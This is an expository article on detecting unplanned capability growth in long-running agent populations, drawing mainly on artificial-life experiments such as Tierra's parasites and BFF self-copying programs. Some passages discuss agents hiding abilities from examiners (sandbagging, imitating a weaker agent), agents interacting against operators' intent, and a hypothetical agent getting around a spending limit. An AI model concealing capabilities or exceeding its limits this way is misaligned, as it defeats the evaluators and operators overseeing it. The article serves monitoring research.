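# Detecting unplanned capability growth in long-running unsupervised agent populations

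## Digital populations, AI agents and what counts as unplanned growth

Artificial life researchers study living systems by building things that behave like them, mostly in software. One of their standard experiments begins with a small program that can copy itself. The researcher starts the program, lets its descendants run without intervening, and then works out what they have become able to do. Companies now run AI agents in a way that looks similar, with many programs running at once for long periods and few people watching. Some of these agents can alter their own instructions or tools, and some can pass their work to other agents. The problem is how to notice when such a population gains an ability nobody planned.

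### Programs that share a computer's memory

A digital population can start from one short program in a block of computer memory. The program's only job is to find free memory, write a copy of itself there and set the copy running. The copies do the same until the memory is full. After that, a new copy needs space that an older program occupies, and every program needs processor time to run. Thomas Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* compares processor time to the energy that living things draw from the sun, and memory to the matter they organize. Ray's system, Tierra, is probably the best-known early example of such a population.

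A digital organism is researchers' term for a program that copies itself with errors and competes for memory or processor time. Occasionally it copies an instruction wrongly. Many such errors break the program, some make no difference, and a few help it copy faster or keep its space. Any population will evolve, whether or not anyone wants it to, if it has copying (offspring inherit what their parents had), variation (offspring sometimes differ) and unequal success (some variants leave more copies than others).

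In much evolutionary software, unequal success comes from a scoring rule that the experimenter writes. The software copies the candidates that score well and discards the rest. Ray called simulations of this type "dead ended", because the designer's rule and list of possible genes limit what can appear. When programs copy themselves, nobody writes the rule. Any trait that helps a program leave more copies spreads, including the ability to exploit a neighbor. Ray wanted organisms to evolve structures or processes "not designed-in or pre-conceived by the creator". Artificial life researchers therefore hope for unplanned abilities, while a company with agents in its accounts department would not welcome them.

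### What an AI agent is

An AI agent works toward a goal through many steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, defines an agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web or delegating to other agents. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. Ordinary software, often called a harness, feeds the model instructions, stores its notes and runs its tools.

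An agent is persistent when something carries over from one job to the next, either because the agent never stops running or because a later session reads what an earlier one wrote down. It is self-modifying when it changes its own code, instructions, memory or tools and keeps the changes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write software, counts an agent that repairs a faulty program as having changed itself only if the experience alters a part of the agent that it later uses, such as a saved note, a new script or the model's own parameters. Notes that no later session opens therefore do not count as self-modification.

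Zhou and colleagues also require that the agent's later work improve. The looser sense, without this requirement, is more useful for monitoring, because a more important change may later build on one that had no visible benefit at first.

Agents of this type are fairly new outside laboratories. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) still described most agent systems as hand-made configurations that stayed the same after deployment. A year later, Zhou and colleagues reviewed a range of commercial coding products that change after deployment. These products mostly alter their harness and stored material that people can inspect, such as memories and skills, rather than the model itself. This helps observers, because a script is far easier to read than model parameters.

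Agents interact when one can affect another, either directly by sending messages or less directly through shared files and tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses the term "agentic AI" only for systems of several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision. But agents can also interact without anyone having arranged it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were using a shared message board, and that together they reached milestones they probably could not have reached alone. An agent population is therefore any set of programs or agents that run at the same time and can affect one another, whether or not their operators intended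 it.

### Capability, and what people mistake for it

A capability is a task that an agent or a group of agents can do reliably when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds in its definition that the conditions matter. An agent may have different capabilities with web access than without it, so the two cases need separate tests.

A single success does not show that an agent has gained a capability. An agent that opens a locked file once may have guessed the password. Zhou and colleagues make this point about software repairs, where a correct fix shows that the agent handled one task but not whether it learned anything it can reuse. Only further trials on new cases can show whether it did.

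A benchmark score also differs from a capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and the score can change while the agent's ability stays the same. It rises if the test questions have leaked into the training data. It can also change when the tester scores the same answers with a different judge, a finding that *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites from earlier work. Even a score without these problems may predict little about how an agent performs in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world.

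The hardest distinction to make is between a new ability and one that was there all along. Researchers say that a test elicits an ability when it gets the agent to show it. A test can fail to elicit an existing ability, for example because the instructions were poor or the agent lacked a tool. Passing a test therefore shows that the agent has the ability, but failing doesn't rule it out.

Mahran argues that the examiner's own powers of discrimination also limit what a test can detect. An agent that can draw at least every distinction the examiner can, and that knows how the examiner sees things, can answer as though it saw less, much as a fluent speaker of French can make a beginner's mistakes. If it imitates a weaker agent exactly, no examiner who looks only at behavior can detect the imitation, however long the questioning. An agent that really does see less cannot pretend to see more,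 because it must give the same answer to two questions it cannot tell apart, and an examiner who can tell them apart will catch it. Behavioral tests can therefore establish a minimum for an agent's powers of discrimination but not a maximum.

Exact imitation is the extreme case, and real concealment is often cruder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to identify models that were hiding their abilities. Further training on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out those models' full performance, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. A jump in scores after such training therefore does not, on its own, show whether the training uncovered an old ability or taught a new one.

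This makes it harder to prove that a population has gained an ability than that it has one. A gain means that the population can do the task now and could not do it before. A test can prove that it can do the task now, but the evidence for the earlier inability is failed tests or, more often, the fact that nobody tried. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen copy of the earlier agent and giving it and the updated agent the same unseen tasks under matched conditions. If the frozen copy also succeeds, the ability is old and was only noticed recently. If it fails where the updated agent succeeds, growth becomes the likelier explanation, though Mahran's argument means that it is never quite certain.

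### Growth that nobody planned

Unplanned capability growth is a lasting gain in what a population can do that its operators neither designed nor expected. If an operator installs a search tool and the agents begin to search, the gain is designed. If the operator tells agents to improve their own coding and they do, the gain is expected, even if nobody foresaw the particular trick that produced it. If the same process also enables them to get around a spending limit, that gain is unplanned. A trick that works one day but that no agent can repeat the next does not count as growth, because the gain did not last.

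The word "expected" in this definition is vague unless operators wrote down their expectations beforehand, because people easily believe afterward that they saw something coming.

Unplanned capability growth also differs from "emergent capabilities", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses to mean abilities that arise unexpectedly during a model's training. Unplanned growth can happen after training, while the model is in use, even if the model itself does not change.

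A population can gain a capability in its individual members or only as a group. If one agent writes a good script and others copy it, each of them can then do the task alone. But when one agent can read a set of files, another can run code and a third holds a password, the group can do a task that each member would fail if tested separately. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, are concerned that simple agents might inadvertently form a collective whose capabilities and goals differ from those of every member.

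Jørgensen and colleagues propose to treat a group as one agent when doing so successfully predicts what the group does. Their worked example is a common type of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. Neither part is built to maximize reward, but together they behave as though they were. A group capability requires less than this, since a group may complete a task together without anything resembling a common goal.

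Group gains are hard to detect with the usual safety tests, which examine one agent at a time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents that pass their individual evaluations can still fail together, and that a round of questions and answers will generally miss such failures because they often take time to emerge and spread. It recommends testing all the agents together in a sandbox, in the configuration they will work in, and letting them interact over many rounds. This is harder to arrange, and how useful the results are depends on how closely the sandbox resembles the real setting.

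### First appearance, takeover and detection

Suppose a company runs 200 agents that process invoices and share a folder of scripts. On March 3 one of them writes a script that logs in to a supplier's website and fetches a missing invoice. Nobody asked for this, and the script works every time. Other agents find it in the folder, and by March 20 more than half of them use it. On April 9 an engineer looking into something else notices this in the access logs.

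The first appearance is on March 3, when the first member of the population has the new ability. The takeover is on March 20, when the ability has spread through most of the population. Detection is on April 9, when an observer notices it. The detection lag, measured from first appearance to detection, is 37 days, and the ability was already in general use for the last 20 of them.

Real cases are seldom this simple. A sharp observer may detect an ability before takeover, and some abilities never take over because only a few agents have a use for them. If only the group as a whole has the ability, first appearance is when the group can first do the task. Investigators also tend to find the date of first appearance last. The engineer knows about April 9 at once but has to work back to March 3 through the script's lineage, the chain of earlier versions it descends from. If the folder keeps no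 history, nobody can measure the lag.

### Open-ended evolution

Artificial life researchers have mostly asked whether a population can keep producing new things, which is a larger question than whether one new ability appeared. In *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report on a 2015 workshop in York, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016) loosely define an open-ended system as one that can produce a continual stream of novel organisms and does not settle into a more or less stable state. They chose the word "ongoing" over "perpetual" because every computer is finite and no finite run can show that novelty will never stop. A researcher can report at most that some measure kept rising until the run ended.

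By 2024 researchers had reached considerable agreement on the outward signs of open-ended evolution. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, name two hallmarks: the ongoing generation of adaptive novelty and the ongoing growth of complexity. They see less agreement about what causes either.

A new feature is "adaptive" if it helps its carriers survive or reproduce. This excludes the random variants that any error-prone copying steadily produces. "Complexity" may refer to the organisms themselves, in which case researchers look at the most complex organism rather than the average, or to the interactions among them, as when a food web gains links while its species stay the same.

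At York, Alastair Channon questioned both hallmarks. He observed that a system can meet the demand for new adaptive traits trivially. If strings of ones and zeros can grow and longer strings are rewarded, new adaptive traits will keep appearing. He also doubted whether growing complexity belonged in the definition, because including it rules out asking whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to grow.

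Taylor and colleagues do not count a single new adaptation, however striking, as open-ended evolution. An operator of AI agents has a lower threshold, because one lasting and unexpected ability may be enough to cause trouble even if the population never produces another. A measure designed to recognize continual novelty may therefore be unsuited to detecting the first new ability, which is one reason to examine what each measure counts.

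### The question

This section describes what digital populations did when researchers left them alone, how the researchers measured it, and what people monitoring deployed agents can learn from it.

There is some reason to expect the older work to carry over, because a population of agents with a shared folder can have all the conditions for evolution. Without anyone intending it, agents can copy scripts and notes and alter them, and some versions can get more use than others.

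There are also reasons to doubt the comparison with digital organisms. They change through random errors, while an agent usually edits a script for a purpose. A script may also combine pieces of ten others, while a simple digital organism has a single parent. In a talk at York, Mark Bedau said that human technology differs from biology in much the same ways, but he still considered it a proper subject for the study of open-ended evolution.

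AI agents are also harder to observe than the digital organisms in Tierra. Ray could extract information on any aspect of Tierra, from its family trees to the workings of a single organism, without disturbing the run. An operator of AI agents may have incomplete logs, a model whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and agents whose actions affect other people's systems.

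## How self-copying programs arise from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's first organism by hand, including its ability to copy itself. Other researchers have instead started without self-copying programs and watched for them to appear. John Koza found that a random search could produce them in the language Lisp, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). In a more recent case, the most closely measured so far, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with random bytes, ran the bytes as programs and waited (*Computational Life*, 2024). This case is convenient for studying detection because self-copying is easy to define and nobody supplied it.

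### A soup of random programs

The experiment starts with 131,072 (2^17) programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The researchers call each string a tape and the collection a "primordial soup". They run the tapes in BFF, their adaptation of a deliberately minimal language named Brainfuck. A byte can take 256 values, but only ten are BFF instructions. The computer skips the others, so a typical tape begins with two or three instructions scattered among about sixty bytes that do nothing.

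BFF programs use two markers, called heads, that point to positions on the tape. Four of the ten instructions move a head one step left or right. Two increase or decrease the byte under the first head by one, and two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's. The last two are square brackets, which repeat the code between them until the byte under the first head is zero. Instructions and data share the tape, so a running program can overwrite itself and anything joined to it.

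In each round, or epoch, the software picks random pairs of tapes and joins each pair end to end. It runs the resulting 128 bytes from the beginning until the program stops or has read 8,192 characters. Then it cuts the string in the middle and puts both halves, with any changes, back in the soup. Random mutations also change bytes at a default rate of 0.024 percent.

The number of tapes stays fixed, and a tape changes only when an instruction writes on it or a mutation alters it. The software never scores, discards or copies tapes, so if copies begin to spread, the programs themselves are making them.

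### What a self-copying program does to its partner

Most early interactions change little or nothing. But if one tape happens to contain a working copying routine and runs first in its pair, it writes itself over its partner, and when the software cuts the string in two, both halves are the same program. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write this like a chemical reaction, S + F → 2S, where S is the self-copying program, or replicator, and F stands for food. The partner contributes only 64 bytes of space, whatever it contained.

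One replicator from the runs, with its nonfunctional characters removed, has a main loop of four instructions: move the write head one step left, copy the byte under the read head, move the read head one step right, and go back to the start. The write head fills the partner's tape from the far end while the read head moves forward through the original, so the copy comes out backward. Reversal would break most programs, but this one is a palindrome, so its reversed copy works as well as the original. At four instructions per byte, copying all 64 bytes takes about 256 steps, well inside the step limit.

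A replicator is more vulnerable when it comes second in its pair, because the code in front of it runs first and may damage it beyond repair. It comes second in about half its interactions, and a new replicator has no other copies that would survive its loss.

### High-order entropy

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had no reliable way in 2024 to examine every tape for self-copying. A replicator might copy only part of itself, put the copy in a slightly different position, or need the help of other programs. They therefore measured the soup as a whole, with a quantity they call high-order entropy:

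high-order entropy = Shannon entropy per character − length of the shortest description per character

Shannon entropy depends only on how often each character occurs. It is high when many characters are about equally common and zero when every character is the same. The second term is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, divided by the number of characters. No general method can compute that length, so the researchers instead used the size of the soup after compressing it with brotli, a standard text compressor. The difference between the two terms measures structure in the order of the characters, which counting them misses.

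For example, if 8,000 letters are drawn at random from A to H, all eight are about equally common, so the Shannon entropy is 3 bits per letter. There is no pattern for a compressor to use, so the shortest description also takes about 3 bits per letter, and the difference between the two is close to zero.

In a text made of 1,000 copies of the string ABCDEFGH, the letters are just as common as before, so the Shannon entropy is still 3 bits per letter. But "print ABCDEFGH 1,000 times" describes the whole text in perhaps 100 bits, or about 0.01 bits per letter, so high-order entropy is now about 2.99. When a replicator takes over, it fills the soup with copies of itself, and high-order entropy jumps for the same reason.

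This measure would also fail to detect a soup filling up with one repeated byte. A text of 8,000 A's, for example, has a Shannon entropy of zero and a very short description, so it scores zero, the same as noise.

Real soups are also messier than the example. Over 1,000 runs, high-order entropy regularly rose during the first 1,000 epochs and on average fell again, which the researchers called strange. A small rise therefore did not prove that replicators had appeared. When the researchers compared mutation rates, they counted a run as having changed state only once high-order entropy reached 1.

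### Finding the first replicator

High-order entropy can show that a soup has changed, but not where the change began. To trace the origin, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave every byte a tracer token that records when and where the byte entered the soup. The idea comes from biology, where researchers follow a substance through the body by making it slightly radioactive. When a program copies a byte, the token is copied too and replaces the token of the overwritten byte. Adding one to a byte or subtracting one from it doesn't change its recorded origin.

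A soup starts with about 8 million different tags, one for each byte. If no replicator takes over, accidental copying slowly reduces the number until it levels off at around 3 million, where mutations create new tags as fast as copying removes old ones. When a replicator does take over, the number drops abruptly and a few tags make up most of the soup. In the run examined in detail, the drop coincided with the jump in high-order entropy.

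They also used the tags to trace the bytes of the winning programs back to the interaction in epoch 2,354 that produced the run's first replicator, and to the tape that held it in epoch 2,355. The engineer in the invoice example would attempt the same reconstruction with a script's version history, but here the record was complete.

That first replicator did not take over the soup immediately because it could not handle zeros, which end loops in BFF. After a period that the researchers call "zero-poisoning", a new family of replicators took over. An observer who dated self-copying from the takeover would have put its origin too late and might also have credited it to the wrong program.

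### How often takeover happened

About 40 percent of 1,000 runs changed state within 16,000 epochs. The timing varied widely, and a few runs changed almost immediately. Antikythera's *Origins*, Agüera y Arcas's book chapter describing the work for general readers, shows the same spread in individual runs, where whole-tape copying took hold after roughly 3, 6 and 15 million interactions.

The replicators in the successful soups mostly seem to have arisen during the runs, rather than being among the 131,072 random programs at the start. In a test of another 1,000 runs, only 3 had changed state after 128 epochs, which is long enough for a replicator present at the start to spread.

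Counting only those 3 runs misses any replicators that appeared and died. To see how often replicators die out, the researchers planted one working replicator in a random soup and again ran it for 128 epochs. The soup changed state in 22 percent of the runs. At that rate, 3 takeovers suggest that roughly 14 soups in 1,000 had a replicator at or soon after the start, which is far fewer than 400.

Mutation was not essential either. Replicators appeared sooner at higher mutation rates, but about half of the runs still changed state when the researchers turned mutation off and fixed the sequence of pairings in advance. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

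The runs with planted replicators may be the most instructive for detection. Each began with a working replicator in the soup, yet in 78 percent of them the aggregate measure showed no change of state by the end. Some of the replicators had presumably been destroyed, but an observer relying on the measure alone could not have known that they had ever existed.

### Why takeover is slower on a grid

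In the soups described so far, any tape can meet any other. If the number of copies doubles at each step, a single replicator needs 16 doublings to fill half of a soup of 131,072 tapes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that a replicator typically took over at least half the soup in about log *n* steps, where *n* is the number of tapes.

The researchers then arranged 32,400 tapes on a grid, 240 wide and 135 high, and let each interact only with tapes at most two places away along each axis. Replicators still arose, but they spread as a wave, because only the copies near its edge had other programs within reach to overwrite. Takeover time is then proportional to the grid's side length, or √*n* for a square grid of *n* tapes. Quadrupling the number of tapes therefore doubles the takeover time on a square grid, whereas in a well-mixed soup it adds only the time the replicator population needs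 for about two more doublings.

This effect is well known among computer scientists who use evolution to solve engineering problems. *Anisotropic selection in cellular genetic algorithms* (2008) notes that the best individual takes over a population faster when each individual has a larger neighborhood. The time an observer has between the first sign of a new ability and its general use therefore depends on which agents can reach each other. A shared folder that every agent reads is closer to the well-mixed soup than to the grid.

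The grid also allowed several kinds of replicator to coexist in different regions and compete where they met. In a well-mixed soup, one kind can spread everywhere before a rival appears.

### Languages that make it easy, and one that does not

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried other languages in case the result was peculiar to BFF. Forth, which keeps its working values in a stack, produced replicators much faster. Almost all of 1,000 Forth soups changed state within 1,000 epochs. In the version they used, one particular byte is a complete replicator. When the stack is empty, it copies itself onto the first byte of the neighboring tape. Programs that copied whole tapes soon followed. They were built on the one-byte copier, which makes it a stepping stone, an earlier ability that a later, more complex one depends on.

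The researchers also ran a Forth variant on one long tape of 65,536 bytes with no boundaries between programs. Poor replicators appeared within seconds, but they filled only their own surroundings with copies before mutations broke them. Replicators that could spread across the whole tape took about a minute, or 180 billion instructions, to appear. High-order entropy rose a little with the first kind and steeply with the second. A modest early rise was therefore a sign of poor replicators in this system, although the researchers could not explain such a rise in BFF.

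Self-copying programs did not arise in SUBLEQ, the exception among the languages tested. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. In principle it can compute anything other languages can. After billions of executions, the soups were still almost completely random. The shortest replicator the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes. They also designed a variant of the language that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none arose there either.

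They suspect that length is a large part of the explanation, because a long sequence is much less likely to form by chance. Even short replicators can be rare. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) reports a test of all of the roughly 209 billion eight-instruction programs in Avida, another system of self-copying programs. Of these, 914 could copy themselves, about one in 230 million, and no shorter program could.

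Length cannot fully explain this, however. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues moved their fast Forth instruction set from paired tapes to the long tape with only small adjustments, and replicators stopped appearing. When they inserted a handwritten one, it took over the entire tape and persisted. The same happened in SUBLEQ, where a single planted replicator often took over quickly. A population can therefore go a very long time without producing an ability that would spread readily if one example came in from outside. Even a long absence of the ability is weak evidence about what would happen if it were introduced.

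The researchers also saw self-copying programs arise in the instruction set of a real microprocessor, the Z80 of 1976. The early replicators usually gave way to sturdier ones that used the chip's built-in command for copying blocks of memory. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same succession on the Z80 when the programs were also given sums to solve.

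### Testing programs one at a time

The 2024 experiments mostly dated the appearance of replicators by when they took over. In July 2026, Knierim, Versari and colleagues revisited the question in *BFF* with a test that examines a single program. Two of the five authors, Agüera y Arcas and Versari, had also worked on the earlier paper. The new results weaken part of what that paper suggested.

The test joins the program to a tape of random noise, with the program first, and runs the pair. It then takes whatever is in the second half, puts that first, adds fresh noise and runs the new pair. After five runs, a true replicator has produced five generations, each copied by the one before. The researchers repeat the chain nine times with different noise.

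They then compare the nine final tapes. In the first half of the tape, they count the positions where at least three of the nine match the original program. In the second half, they count the positions where at least three agree with one another. The program's score is the lower of the two counts, from 0 to 64, and they treat a score of 48 or more as self-copying. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they report much the same results with any threshold above about 20.

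The number of runs matters because some replicators reverse their code each time they copy themselves. After five runs, the first half of the tape holds the fourth copy, which matches the original because it has been reversed an even number of times. The second half holds the fifth copy, which is backward, so the researchers compare second halves only with other second halves.

Small differences do not count against a program, since a replicator may not copy bytes that have no function. The test can still be wrong. Knierim and colleagues describe a program that is mostly two alternating byte values, with a four-byte copying routine near the front. Each copy is shifted two bytes further along the tape. Because the pattern repeats every two bytes, 56 of the 64 bytes still match and the score is very high, but the routine eventually wraps around to the front of the tape and is destroyed.

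Adami and LaBar (2015) met a similar problem in *From Entropy to Information* when they searched Avida for replicators. Many programs divided into two offspring that could not reproduce, so Adami and LaBar counted a program only if its offspring could also copy themselves. Both tests therefore check for a continuing ability to copy rather than a single successful copy.

### Was interaction a good way to search?

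The direct test let Knierim and colleagues record the first replicator even if it disappeared a moment later. In ordinary BFF soups, the first replicator appeared after an average of about 2.5 million interactions across 100 runs. Each interaction can change two programs, so this amounts to about 5 million programs tested.

The researchers compared the soup with methods in which programs never interact. The simplest was to generate tapes at random and test each one. With all 256 byte values equally likely, it took about 29 million programs to find a self-copying one, roughly six times as many as the soup needed. But only a few byte values are instructions, and the results were very different when the researchers changed how likely each value was. To answer the objection that a completely new tape introduces far more change than an interaction does, they also tried a method that keeps the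 existing tapes and redraws each byte with a small probability.

| Odds for each new byte | Programs tested per replicator, all bytes new | Programs tested per replicator, 1 byte in 200 redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 29 million | 950 million |
| Frequencies that BFF soups write shortly before takeover | 1.7 million | 35 million |
| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 | 7.9 million |
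| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 | 1.9 million |

The value 64 helps by making it easier for the two heads to start exactly one tape apart, in matching positions on the two programs. With those odds, random change beat the soup's 5 million even when it altered only one byte in 200.

The frequencies in the second row came from running the soup, so interaction may be valuable because it discovers which bytes are useful. Knierim and colleagues answer with the third row, where a simple rule that doesn't use the soup's output does even better. A person who knew which bytes were instructions had to write that rule, which limits the result to a comparison of search methods but doesn't show that interaction is a powerful one.

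Adami and LaBar had seen a similar effect in Avida. They found 58 replicators among a billion random programs of 15 instructions. When they generated another billion programs using the instruction frequencies of those 58, they found 14,495 replicators.

The main observation of 2024, that self-copying programs arise from random code with no goal set and can do so without mutation, still holds. So does the conclusion that most of them were not there at the start, even after allowing for those that appeared and died. In BFF, interaction is better at producing replicators than blind sampling but worse than sampling with sensible odds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called self-modification the "main culprit", which is easy to misread as meaning that interaction is especially good at producing replicators.

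### Replicators that appear but never spread

In *Origins*, Agüera y Arcas argues that replicators form through mergers, as short, imperfect copiers combine into longer ones, and that these mergers matter more for innovation than random mutation does. If he is right, preventing the mergers should prevent replicators from forming.

Knierim and colleagues limited either the depth or the width of mergers. They define a merger as the copying, in one stretch, of two or more bytes that no program had copied together before. Mergers can build on earlier mergers, and a merger's depth is the number of these layers. Its width is the number of separate parent strings behind it. Whenever an interaction exceeded the limit, they canceled it and restored both tapes.

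Replicators kept appearing, and even a limit of 2 only slowed them somewhat. When the researchers forbade copying altogether, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, 40 percent of runs still produced a replicator within 50 million epochs. But the limits did prevent replicators from taking over. A likely reason is that a new replicator's first complete copy of itself is also a merger, often a deep or wide one, so the software cancels it every time.

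The first replicator in BFF can therefore arise without mergers. Mergers may still matter afterward, as *Origins* also argues, since Knierim and colleagues tested only how the first replicator arises. Takeover does require programs to interact, because a program that never interacts with another has nowhere to put its copies.

In these restricted soups, compression would show nothing unusual throughout the run, while the direct test would keep finding programs that could copy themselves. The 2024 method recorded when replicators took over, and the 2026 method recorded when they first appeared. Neither paper gives an average interval between the two events in the same runs. Subtracting one paper's times from the other's would not give that interval, because Knierim and colleagues mainly used a variant of BFF with a single copying instruction that also moves the read head, which may make replicators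 more or less likely to arise.

General activity in the soup can rise before replicators take over, but an observer without a direct test would find this hard to rely on as a warning because it does not happen consistently across closely related versions of the language. *Origins* reports that the amount of computation per interaction climbs steadily before takeover. In Knierim and colleagues' main variant, the share of bytes that changed in an interaction similarly grew from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, then rose sharply as replicators spread. In their other variants, the share tended to stay level until the takeover had begun, and they did not investigate why.

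The direct test has its own drawback, because somebody has to decide beforehand what to test for. Knierim and colleagues knew they were looking for self-copying and could define success in advance. Measuring compression doesn't require this knowledge and will detect almost anything that fills the soup with copies, including programs whose method nobody has thought of.

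## Parasites and other unplanned strategies in Tierra

Tierra's first program could only copy itself. Ray reported in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that its descendants had evolved parasitism, immunity to parasites and ways of cheating one another, none of which he had written into the system.

### How Tierra works

Tierra's memory held about 60,000 instructions. Ray ran the system on a virtual computer, a machine that exists only in software, so the real computer treated Tierra's programs only as data. He did this chiefly because he feared that programs evolving in real machine code could turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

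The ancestor is 80 instructions long. It finds its own beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves that much free memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, splits the copy off as a separate program, and starts again. By the time the system has executed about 400,000 instructions, some 375 programs fill 80 percent of the memory.

Each program has its own virtual processor, and the programs take turns running for a short time. Once memory is 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, so older ones tend to die first, but a program that makes errors moves up. The reaper frees a dead program's space without erasing its code.

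Variation comes mainly from bit flips. Tierra flips one bit in memory for about every 10,000 instructions executed, and one bit in a new copy for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally execute incorrectly, for example by adding two instead of one.

Tierra's most unusual feature is that its jumps search for a matching pattern of instructions, whereas jumps in most machine languages go to a numbered address. Ray borrowed this method from proteins, which attach to one another where their shapes fit. Two of Tierra's 32 instructions do nothing and serve only as the 0s and 1s of labels. A jump followed by the pattern 0001 goes to the nearest complementary label, 1110. The search can run past the end of the program, usually for 200 to 400 instructions. Programs can read and run each other's code but can't write in each other's memory.

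### A parasite from one flipped bit

The ancestor marks its beginning with the label 1111 and its end with 1110. Its copying routine, in the second half of the program, has the label 1100. If a bit flip changes the third digit of that label to 1, it becomes 1110, the same as the end marker.

A program with this mutation searches forward for its end, reaches the false marker first, calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. Ray's printed code shows that the mutant has also lost the only label it could use to find its own copying routine, so it needs a neighbor's routine even to make this short copy.

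The 45-instruction offspring can measure itself and reserve memory, but it has no copying routine, so it cannot reproduce alone. If an ordinary program lies within range, however, the offspring's search for 1100 leads to that program's copying routine. The routine uses the address and length stored in the processor's registers, its small internal stores, to determine what to copy. Those registers hold the parasite's address and length, so the neighbor's code copies the parasite and then returns control to it.

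A parasite doesn't directly harm its host, but it has less to copy, so it reproduces faster and competes for the same space. Ray found that parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They rarely eliminated their hosts. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' searches failed, and the resulting errors moved the parasites up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recovered, and the cycle repeated.

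### Immunity, theft and cheating

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted parasites. When Ray put one parasite between two of them, the parasite reproduced for a while and then died out, although it could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely. Populations of these resistant programs lasted for long periods while parasites repeatedly appeared and failed to spread.

Occasionally a parasite of 51 instructions managed to invade. One that Ray tested was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one. The system had already named 14 other genotypes (exact sequences of instructions) of the same length, and none of them could invade. The seven instructions may have come from another program, since parasites copy sloppily and move pieces of code around, probably because they cannot distinguish live code from dead or half-copied code.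 Once parasites were present, evolution could continue without any bit flips, much as it did in BFF.

Hyper-parasites exploited the parasites in turn. One example differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions, but two changes let it take over a parasite's processor. Its copying routine never returns control to the caller, and it measures itself again after every copy. When a parasite's processor enters the routine, it stays there, and its registers soon hold the hyper-parasite's address and length, so from then on it copies the hyper-parasite. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, calls the parasite's strategy "informational" parasitism, because it only borrows code, and the hyper-parasite's strategy "energy" parasitism, because it takes processor time.

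Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left populations of close relatives. Social programs then evolved that could reproduce only beside others like themselves. To measure itself, such a program jumps to a label at the end of the neighbor before it in memory, and execution continues past the neighbor's end into the program's own beginning. Sharing labels let these programs shrink to 61 instructions, which Ray thought was their advantage. Cheaters of 27 instructions exploited this cooperation by settling between two social programs and capturing the processor as it passed from one to the other.

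All of this happened within about a billion instructions. In other experiments, programs shrank to their minimum length in as few as 300 million instructions, which Ray says took a few hours of computing. The whole sequence therefore probably took a day at most.

### The genebank

No one could read every new program at that speed, so Ray wrote an automatic archive, the genebank. One version saved a genotype to disk once it had reproduced twice and at least one offspring was an exact copy. Each entry recorded the genotype's parent, its time and date of origin, and the number of instructions and errors in its first two reproductions. The parents' names were enough to reconstruct the whole family tree. An operator of AI agents could log the ancestry of the agents' scripts in much the same way.

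Over several days, the genebank collected 29,275 genotypes of 305 different lengths. Of these, 191 were 45 instructions long, but only 7 were 44 long and 7 were 46 long. Someone who knew nothing about parasites could have seen from these counts that 45 was special, but not why. Each entry holds a program's code, and parasitism depends on what the program does to others. To recognize it, somebody has to run the program alone, see that it fails to replicate, and then run it again beside a host. *Tierra's missing neutrality* describes a systematic way to do this after a run, by pitting the stored genotypes against each other in pairs and recording the outcomes.

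The archive could also miss programs because it saved only those that had made exact copies of themselves. The mutant with the false end marker would not be saved, because its offspring have 45 instructions rather than 80. More seriously, Ray saw periods of rapid change in which many programs could reproduce but none had offspring of its own length, so the archive would save little from these periods.

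A later version of Tierra saved a genotype to the genebank only after its population reached a threshold, usually around 10. Standish (2009), in *Complexity of Networks (reprise)*, also found that this version recorded whether a program had used another's code but not which program the code belonged to. Standish had to modify the software to log both programs in order to map which programs exploited which.

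Detection also depends on how often someone checks the population. In several long runs in which the system favored neither large nor small programs, program lengths stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs about 400 to 800 instructions long then took over within 1 or 2 million executed instructions. Someone who checked every 100 million instructions would have seen the change only after it was complete.

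### The run that nobody examined until the end

Ray let one run continue for 15 billion instructions without examining it in detail. When he looked at a program from the end of the run, he found that it used loop unrolling, a technique human programmers also use.

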